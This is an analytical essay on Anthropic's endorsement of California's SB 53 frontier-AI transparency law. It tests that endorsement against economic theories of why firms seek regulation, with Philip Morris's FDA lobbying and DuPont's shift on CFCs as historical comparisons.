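# Anthropic's endorsement of California SB 53 as a test of whether AI developers will back binding rules

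## SB 53 and the claim it is used to test

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, Google and Meta, endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing. On the day of the endorsement, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic has since committed $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards.

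Both acts appear to conflict with the common expectation that frontier AI companies will not support binding rules on themselves. A binding rule here means a legal obligation with a penalty for breach, as opposed to a voluntary commitment. How much the acts conflict with the expectation depends on what the law requires and on what exactly the expectation is.

### Where the law came from and whom it covers

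State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53. Its sponsors, which in California means the outside groups that promote a bill, were the youth-led non-profit Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Wiener had tried once before. His SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI* (2025), describes as a stricter version of the new law, passed the legislature in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. Newsom's veto message complained that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models and lacked a grounding in evidence. To supply the evidence, Newsom asked three academics for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026),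 in *Trust but Verify*, disclose in a note on their own authorship.)

The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It takes no side on any bill. Its approach is "trust but verify." Developers know most about their own models, so the state should draw on that knowledge, require them to disclose what they find, and have someone else check it. The case for checking rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid to keep the question looking open. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, and that third-party risk assessment is essential. They also show that developers were disclosing little. On a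 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

SB 53 followed this advice more fully on disclosure than on checking. Until early September 2025, the bill also required independent audits from 2030. Amendments dated 5 September removed that requirement, along with much else, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill three days later. Ziosi and colleagues still count the law as an example of "trust but verify" because it gives public bodies some power to test what companies claim.

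AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, sets thresholds for computing power and revenue that determine who must comply. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. SB 53's revenue threshold was $100 million before the September amendments.

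Both thresholds are open to question. Three business associations that wanted further amendments objected that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group had already warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, which supports their objection. Anthropic worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. From January 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

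The act defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of model behavior: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

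SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they blow the whistle, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The act lists ten matters that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors and cybersecurity. But it lets the company decide how to handle each one and does not say how safe a model must be, which makes it a transparency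 law.

### From the SB 1047 veto to December 2026

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and commissions the working group.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 17 June 2025: The working group publishes its final report.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener adds the transparency duties to SB 53, which until then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and cites the Senate vote in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).
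- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses the bill, three days after the narrowing amendments.
- 13 September 2025: The state Senate gives final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signs on 29 September.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 21 July 2026: Anthropic announces a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which brings its total to $40 million, as Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation* reports.
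- 18 September 2026: Newsom orders state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on kill switches.
- October 2026: New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.
- December 2026: SB 53 nears the end of its first year. The first annual state reports on incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions fall due on 1 January 2027.

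### Two versions of the claim

The expectation that developers oppose binding rules can mean either of two things:

1. The strong version: no frontier developer will back binding rules or pay for the campaign to get them.
2. The weak version: developers back binding rules only while the rules cost them little, so other people must pay for the push for stricter ones.

The argument for the strong version is that frontier models take enormous amounts of capital, investors want a return, and a company that accepted limits its rivals escaped would fall behind and lose its funding. Any company still at the frontier must therefore be fighting regulation. At most, this shows that a developer will resist rules that hurt its profits, which leaves out rules that cost it nothing or cost its competitors more.

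Perhaps for that reason, even a severe critic of the companies stops short of the strong version. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) that all US frontier companies oppose strong regulation to varying degrees, while some support weak regulation. He says Anthropic makes better recommendations than its rivals but still basically opposes anything beyond transparency, which is almost exactly the first half of the weak version. He also notes that Anthropic supported SB 53 and that Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, endorsed SB 1047 the year before, both of which count against the strong version.

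Reporters supplied a supporting premise, that the industry had made SB 53 easy to accept before any company endorsed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech lobbying had weakened the law. KQED made the same point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The second half of the weak version, about who must pay, is advice to donors and campaigners, and it follows only if the first half is true. Moses (2026) disputes the first half in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses agrees that AI companies tend to oppose giving government the power to shut models down, but thinks a well-written law with binding safety requirements could very likely win their support. If that prediction is right, the first half is false and the advice doesn't follow. But Moses gives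 no example of a developer backing such a law. The same post repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety in California's legislature. If the weak version is true, stricter state rules depend on a group about that size and its funders.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a counterexample to the strong version, that no developer will back binding rules, because SB 53 imposes a legal obligation with a penalty attached. A defender could answer that a duty to publish what companies already publish is not *really* binding. But the defender would then be giving up the strong version by conceding that developers will back a rule that is easy to comply with.

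The weak version is much harder to refute, because it predicts the endorsement. Anthropic (2025), in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told KQED much the same. The legislature's findings in the act note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying* (2025), described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments. Since the company, the bill's author and the legislature all indicated that the law mostly writes down existing practice, the endorsement cannot count as evidence against the weak version. Amodei did add that the bill could go further, and Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure and for rules that regulators could update, but these requests also required little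 of the company.

Still, ease of compliance cannot fully explain Anthropic's endorsement. Anthropic named OpenAI among the companies with similar practices, so the law should have been easy for OpenAI to comply with too, but OpenAI opposed it. This is consistent with the weak version of the claim, that developers back *only* rules they can easily comply with, because they need not back every such rule. But something else must then explain why Anthropic endorsed the law and OpenAI did not.

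The weak version also risks becoming impossible to refute. If "costs little" has no fixed meaning, any rule a developer supports can be said to cost little simply because the developer supported it. The measure therefore has to be chosen before the rule is judged. One possible measure is the penalty, which at $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a smaller share for all the others. Better measures are how far a rule goes beyond what the company already does, and whether it can delay or stop a release. Support for a rule that ranks high on those measures would count against the first half of the weak version. Anthropic's $40 million is relevant to the second half. If a developer funds a group that really does push for stricter rules, then it is false that others must fund that push.

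### Three questions that people run together

Anthropic's conduct raises three separate questions: whether it is unusual, whether it is sincere, and whether it helps get binding rules passed. People arguing about the company often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

The first method compares what each company did about the same bill, and much of the evidence is on the public record. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters, and the committee lists several business associations as opponents. This comparison doesn't depend on why Anthropic supported the bill, so readers who think the company cynical and readers who think it principled can agree on the result. But it covers only public positions, and Stein-Perlman's impression is that the companies are more hostile to regulation in private.

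Sincerity is harder to establish, because the same act can fit more than one motive. Anthropic's main argument for the bill was that, without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work, whereas a law would create a level playing field. A company worried about catastrophe would say this, but so would one that already bears the cost of disclosure and wants its rivals to bear it too, and a company can be both. Only conduct that would be unprofitable for a purely commercial firm, sometimes called a costly signal, can help separate the two motives.

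Even if Anthropic endorsed SB 53 sincerely, the endorsement may not have helped. KQED judged at the time that Anthropic's support could help pass the bill and persuade Newsom to sign it, and the final vote came five days after the endorsement. But the bill had just lost the provisions its opponents disliked most, and it drew on a report the governor had commissioned, so it may well have passed anyway. A sincere endorsement could even do harm if praise for a disclosure law made it easier for legislators to require nothing more than disclosure.

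A binding rule can also pass and do little good. Stein-Perlman thought SB 53 and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, were too weak to matter much, but deferred to trusted experts who considered them substantially good. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. If they are right, anything that helped SB 53 pass had a larger effect. Their claim is less convincing for New York, where both houses of the legislature had passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed SB 53.

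The motive behind an endorsement matters a good deal for predicting what Anthropic will do when a bill is against its interests, though it hardly matters to a campaigner who wants votes for a particular bill.

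## What economic theory predicts when a company asks to be regulated

Economists have studied companies that ask for regulation since at least the 1970s, and most of their explanations are unflattering. A company may want rules that keep new competitors out, rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it, rules that a moral campaign has made respectable, or mild rules that head off strict ones. A more favorable explanation is that the company wants to be careful but competition makes it too hard to be careful alone. Any of these motives could lead a company to back some rule, but they differ in which rules it would back and which it would fight, so the explanations can be tested.

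### Capture and the control of entry

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Keeping competitors out is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to bother finding out about it, while the industry gains enough to make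 it worth giving politicians votes and campaign money.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, US states set looser weight limits on trucks where trucks competed less with the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, as he acknowledged.

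If capture explains an AI company's support for regulation, the company should want a requirement that newcomers must meet to enter the market, such as a license. SB 53 requires no license, and its main duties don't apply to companies with revenue of $500 million or less. This is evidence against capture, but weaker than it seems, because Stigler expected small firms to win concessions. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Large AI companies might likewise have wanted a barrier to entry but had to accept an exemption to get the law passed. Even so, an exemption this large makes SB 53 a weak barrier to newcomers.

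A rule can also help large firms without being a bad rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis. Drug approval may protect patients, and bank rules adopted after the 2008 crisis may have made banks safer, but both impose costs that large firms bear more easily. Showing that a rule suits incumbents is therefore not enough to establish capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, companies that weaken a good bill are also engaging in capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, meant capture in Stigler's older sense when he accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, a charge that Amodei rejected.

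### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can gain from a rule that keeps no one out of the market, as long as the rule is harder on its competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) modeled when this is profitable, using a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A new rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm must also comply, but it gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the dominant firm to take losses at the start or bankrupt its rivals. Their example is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

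In symbols, it is enough for the strategy to pay that

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the term in square brackets equals 3. The rule must then add more than three times as much to the small firms' marginal cost as to the dominant firm's average cost.

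A disclosure law fits this model badly. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the law hardly changes the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. But Salop and Scheffman also describe how higher average costs can push some small firms out of the market and deter others from entering. This effect matters most for a disclosure law, and it depends on how large the cost of complying is relative to a company's revenue.

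Suppose that compliance costs every company $5 million a year. The figures here are illustrative.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, with no exemption | Cost with SB 53's $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With no exemption, the smallest company's burden, as a share of revenue, is 500 times the largest company's. The exemption spares the smallest company, which the law would have hurt most, from everything except incident reporting. The heaviest remaining burden is 1% of revenue, for a company just above the threshold. Under the bill's earlier $100 million threshold, it would have been 5%.

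The law could therefore burden a rival more than Anthropic, relative to revenue, only if the rival has trained a model above the computing threshold and has revenue above $500 million but below Anthropic's. Google and Meta have far more revenue than Anthropic, so the same $5 million is a smaller share of theirs. A small AI laboratory inside a large group can still meet the revenue threshold, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The relative burden could be larger for either Anthropic or OpenAI, but the difference would be trivial, since $5 million is 0.05% of $10 billion in revenue. If Anthropic backed SB 53 to raise its rivals' costs, the targets must mainly have been mid-sized frontier developers or start-ups that expect to become one.

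Existing practice could widen the gap. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new spending and competitors would have to match them. A rival that publishes nothing would pay the full $5 million, while Anthropic would pay only for whatever it doesn't already do. But $5 million is only 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion. If disclosure hurts a rival of that size, the harm probably comes from what it has to reveal.

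### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of costly rules. His explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), is named after two groups that support laws banning the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it closes the legal bars and liquor stores for the day.

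According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the moral group gives politicians a public reason to pass the law, while the commercial group, which expects to profit, supplies money and stays in the background. Once the law is in force, the moral group monitors its enforcement, which protects the commercial group's profits for free.

The two groups want different details in the rule. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this requirement. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because it took away the advantage of their cleaner western competitors. Yandle therefore looks for rules that prescribe a technology, go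 easier on existing plants than on new ones, or exempt existing companies. SB 53 prescribes no technology and does not favor established developers over new ones, so it shows few of these signs.

Another of Yandle's cases suggests that accepting a real cost doesn't prove a company's sincerity, because the company may still profit from the rule overall. To protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres. The same protections put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81%.

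The R Street Institute, a US think tank, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either role, because it makes the moral argument itself and might also profit. Yandle had already found bootleggers dressed as Baptists in climate policy. He also wrote that once you know the theory, you see such alliances everywhere. I count that against it as a test of motive, because almost any law that does some good will also make somebody money.

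### Backing a mild law to avoid a strict one

A company that expects regulation anyway may want to choose which regulation it gets. Suppose a mild law would cost it $5 million and a strict one $500 million (again, illustrative figures). Backing the mild law only has to lower the chance of the strict one by more than one percentage point to save the company money, since 1% of $500 million is $5 million.

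A mild law could lower the chance of a stricter one. Legislators who have just acted feel less pressure to act again, and opponents of a stricter bill can ask them to wait and see how the first law works. The mild law also becomes the template for later proposals. Several of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies were already setting the agenda in this way through voluntary commitments. Wei and colleagues list Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, among the examples.

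A company with this motive should back mild rules and oppose strict ones. Its support should be strongest when a strict bill has a real chance of passing, and it should want the mild law to override stricter laws elsewhere. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the fight over SB 1047 and after the bill's audit requirement was removed, timing that fits this motive reasonably well.

A company that backs a mild law to prevent further regulation may not succeed, because the law can also be a first step toward more. SB 53 may have been such a step if it inspired laws in other states, and Newsom has since asked for advice on the kind of independent checks that the legislature removed from the bill.

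### Being careful when competitors are not

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both are hasty, each gets 2. If only one is hasty, it wins the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets 1. Whatever the other does, each developer gets 1 more by being hasty, so both are hasty and get 2, although both would prefer 3. A penalty larger than 1 for being hasty would make being careful the better choice. Each developer would therefore vote for such a penalty on itself, provided that it also applied to the other.

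When Anthropic argues for a level playing field, it is describing a collective-action problem. The argument could work even if the company cared only about profit, as long as a disaster at one developer would ruin business for all of them.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem between a company that creates a general-purpose model and the specialists that adapt it for particular uses, so it supports the story about competing developers only by analogy. A regulator sets minimum safety standards, and the companies then choose how much to invest in safety and performance. Suitable standards for both players work as a commitment mechanism, making the technology safer and better-performing than it would be with no regulation or with rules for only one player. Weak standards for the specialists alone can make it less safe. This result is awkward for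 companies that want governments to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models, a preference that three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported.

A developer in such a race should want rules that cover all its serious competitors, penalties large enough to deter violations, and outside checks that show whether the others are complying. It could accept a strict rule more easily than one that competitors can evade. SB 53 meets these requirements only in part, because a developer can comply by publishing a framework that lets it keep rushing.

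### What researchers have found about capture in AI policy

The evidence so far gives more support to the fear that AI companies weaken rules than to the fear that they seek strict ones to block competitors. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, before SB 53 was introduced. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and this argument holds up better today.

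*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Of the 75 articles from Reuters, 42 predate 2025 and 33 come from the first three months of that year, so the Reuters sample cannot cover the fight over SB 53.

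The study does not measure how much capture occurs, and its categories cannot settle whether Anthropic's endorsement is an example of it. Lobbying counts as a mechanism of capture whether the company wants a stricter law or a weaker one. "Ethics washing," which means posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, is closer to the accusation against Anthropic, but a researcher would have to decide whether the action was meaningful before applying the label. The coding also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles.

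Writers who argue from theory worry more about strict rules. The abstract of Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), reproduced on Longterm Wiki, warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf and says this is because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Yet *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of capture, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones.

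*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) raises a different concern, that companies' safety techniques and evaluation frameworks also serve to influence the law against oversight. This concern applies to SB 53 because it relies on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

### What an endorsement can reveal about motive

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn which applicants are productive when all of them claim to be. He answered that a signal such as education separates two groups only if it costs them different amounts. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else.

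If the level is 0.5, even the less productive group pays only 0.5 to gain 1, so everybody gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. If the level is 1.5, the less productive group would pay 1.5 to gain 1, so it skips the education, while the more productive group pays 0.75 for the same gain and gets it. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the groups.

Support for regulation can work the same way. A sincere company would give up some profit to reduce catastrophic risk, while a strategic one backs only rules that raise its profit. An expensive rule is a smaller net loss for the sincere company because it values the added safety. Both kinds of company can afford a cheap rule, so support for one doesn't distinguish them, just as the education level of 0.5 doesn't distinguish workers.

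Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Suppose that an observer starts out thinking Anthropic is as likely to be sincere as strategic. A sincere company would back a cheap rule 95% of the time and a strategic one 80% of the time, since it wants the good publicity. After seeing the company back the rule, the observer should put the probability of sincerity at

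(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.54

The endorsement has moved the observer from 50% to 54%. Now take an expensive rule, which a sincere company would back 60% of the time and a strategic one 5% of the time:

(0.60 × 0.5) ÷ (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.92

The strength of an endorsement as evidence of sincerity depends on the ratio between the two companies' chances of backing the rule, which is about 1.2 for the cheap rule and 12 for the expensive one. Even a long run of endorsements of cheap rules is weak evidence, because the same wish for good publicity could explain all of them. Opposing a cheap rule is more revealing. On these numbers, a company that did so would have only a 20% chance of being sincere, although in practice it might have an honest objection, such as a preference for federal law.

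Support for an expensive rule is good evidence only if the rule is still expensive after subtracting what the company gains from it, as Weyerhaeuser's profits show. The bill must also have a real chance of passing, since a company risks little by endorsing a strict bill that everyone expects to fail. Concern for reputation can also make the evidence weaker. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas Anthropic deals with legislators, customers and recruits regularly. A strategic company might back an expensive rule to earn their trust. If it did so 30% of the time instead of 5%, the observer's estimate would fall from 92% to 67%.

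The following observations would help to tell the five accounts apart.

| Observation | More likely under | Less likely under |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks for a license, or for a technical standard that it already meets | Capture; raising rivals' costs; bootleggers and Baptists | Forestalling stricter rules |
| It asks legislators to exempt smaller competitors | Collective action, if those competitors pose little danger | Capture; raising rivals' costs |
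| It withdraws support when a bill loses a detail that favored it, while safety campaigners stay | Bootleggers and Baptists; raising rivals' costs | Collective action |
| It backs a mild law only if that law overrides stricter ones | Forestalling stricter rules | Collective action |
| It backs outside checks on every developer, itself included, when it could have avoided them | Collective action | Forestalling stricter rules |
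| It backs a rule that could delay its own releases, gives it no advantage over rivals and may well pass | Collective action | The other four accounts |

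## Earlier cases of companies backing rules on themselves

Companies in other industries have also broken with their competitors to ask for regulation, and in a few cases later evidence shows why. The best documented case is Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, because a 1998 legal settlement with US states required it to make its internal papers public.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

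In August 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, treating them as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Three weeks before the ruling, Philip Morris had said publicly that it was open to some regulation. It then spent years lobbying Congress to give the FDA much of the authority the company had sued to block.

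McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, analyzed about 3,000 company documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001. They conclude that Philip Morris supported regulation mainly to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In the company's polling, 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of it, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also saw backing a mild law as a way to avoid a strict one, because they thought that regulation was coming anyway and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

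Philip Morris tested its explanations for supporting regulation in 12 focus groups before giving them publicly. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company's public case stressed stability and predictability. This makes motives harder to infer from public statements, since a company may admit to self-interest simply because the admission tests well.

In 2001 the company backed two Republican bills, one in each chamber of Congress, and fought anything stronger. When Senate staff drafted a clause that would have removed some of the industry's protection from lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill." In the 1990s, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*, the company had also worked through trade associations and other businesses to oppose a Massachusetts requirement to disclose cigarette ingredients.

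The company was not open about its support, either. A senior vice president told the *Washington Post* that it had "significant problems" with the House bill, while its public relations firm appears to have been drafting talking points for the bill's sponsor. One of the company's lawyers also pointed out to a member of Congress that its competitors' opposition would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco. Opposition from the rest of an industry is therefore weak evidence that a company is acting against its own interests.

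Philip Morris had good reason to expect the rules to hurt its competitors more. It had about half of the US cigarette market, and Reynolds, its nearest competitor, had 28%. Reynolds and another rival, Lorillard, complained of a competitive disadvantage, and analysts thought that limits on advertising would lock in Marlboro's lead. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) argues that the company had captured the legislation. But it also argues that less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market, which is a problem for the competitive explanation because Philip Morris could gain market share and still sell fewer cigarettes.

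### Whether its support weakened the law

A new bill in 2004 won the support of both Philip Morris and the main health organizations. *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit* (Givel, 2005) compared the bill with the principles the company had set out in 1999 and found it compatible with almost all of them. In *FDA legislation* (2007), Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and supported the bill, argued that it was the company that had changed its position. He wrote that the bill left out the loopholes of the 2001 versions and that every other tobacco company opposed it.

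They can both be right. The company achieved its broadest aims, such as keeping cigarettes legal for adults, but lost on several details. This can be seen by comparing the law passed in 2009 with what McDaniel and Malone found the company asking for in 2001, using Myers's account of the bill and the list of provisions in *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009).

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
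|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
| The word "light" on packs | Keep it | Banned |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Federal override of state law | Keep the existing clause | Repealed for advertising, but states may not set their own product standards |

McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company endorsed the 2004 bill knowing it would fail, in which case the endorsement carried little risk. But the company kept supporting similar bills until one passed, which counts against their suspicion.

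Barker thought that no such law was plausible without Philip Morris's backing. Glantz and colleagues reply, in effect, that this was no longer true. Health groups had negotiated the terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and they didn't ask for more after the 2008 election. The Senate passed the law by 79 votes to 19, which suggests it could have been somewhat stronger, although some of those votes may have depended on the company's support. Most likely, Philip Morris made a law more probable in the early 2000s and then held it to terms that had become too generous to the company by 2009.

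*The Faltering Promise of FDA Tobacco Regulation* (Berman, 2018) found that the law had no perceptible effect on smoking, which kept falling slowly, as before. Courts had struck down the graphic warnings and the limits on color in advertisements. The FDA's advisers estimated in 2011 that banning menthol cigarettes would save more than 300,000 lives by 2050, but the agency had not banned them. During the Obama administration, it set no standards for what a cigarette may contain. Jenson's *Success from failure* likewise describes an agency that struggled to use its robust authority.

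Philip Morris's support was not the only cause of this. Reynolds, which had opposed the law, led the court challenge to the advertising limits. But the law did give established companies an important advantage. It exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from the costly review that new products must pass, the sort of exemption Yandle told people to look for.

An older tobacco law is more like SB 53 because it required disclosure. In 1965 Congress made cigarette companies print a health warning on every pack. In exchange, it banned states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. According to Glantz and colleagues, this ban blocked stronger measures for decades, and the companies used the warnings as a defense when smokers sued them. The warning was a reasonable rule, and most of the harm came from the ban attached to it.

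### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont also changed sides, and this time the law worked. In the mid-1970s it had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. But it also argued for delay and helped organize an industry group to resist further regulation.

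*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change mainly by profit. American restrictions on spray cans had left producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes but had stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs remained available. The substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. A legal limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes.

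In 1985 British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's own scientists then concluded that growing production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company gave conditional support to international limits. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 10. DuPont also preferred a treaty to stricter American rules, and wanted assurance that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, required a 50 percent cut in CFC production.

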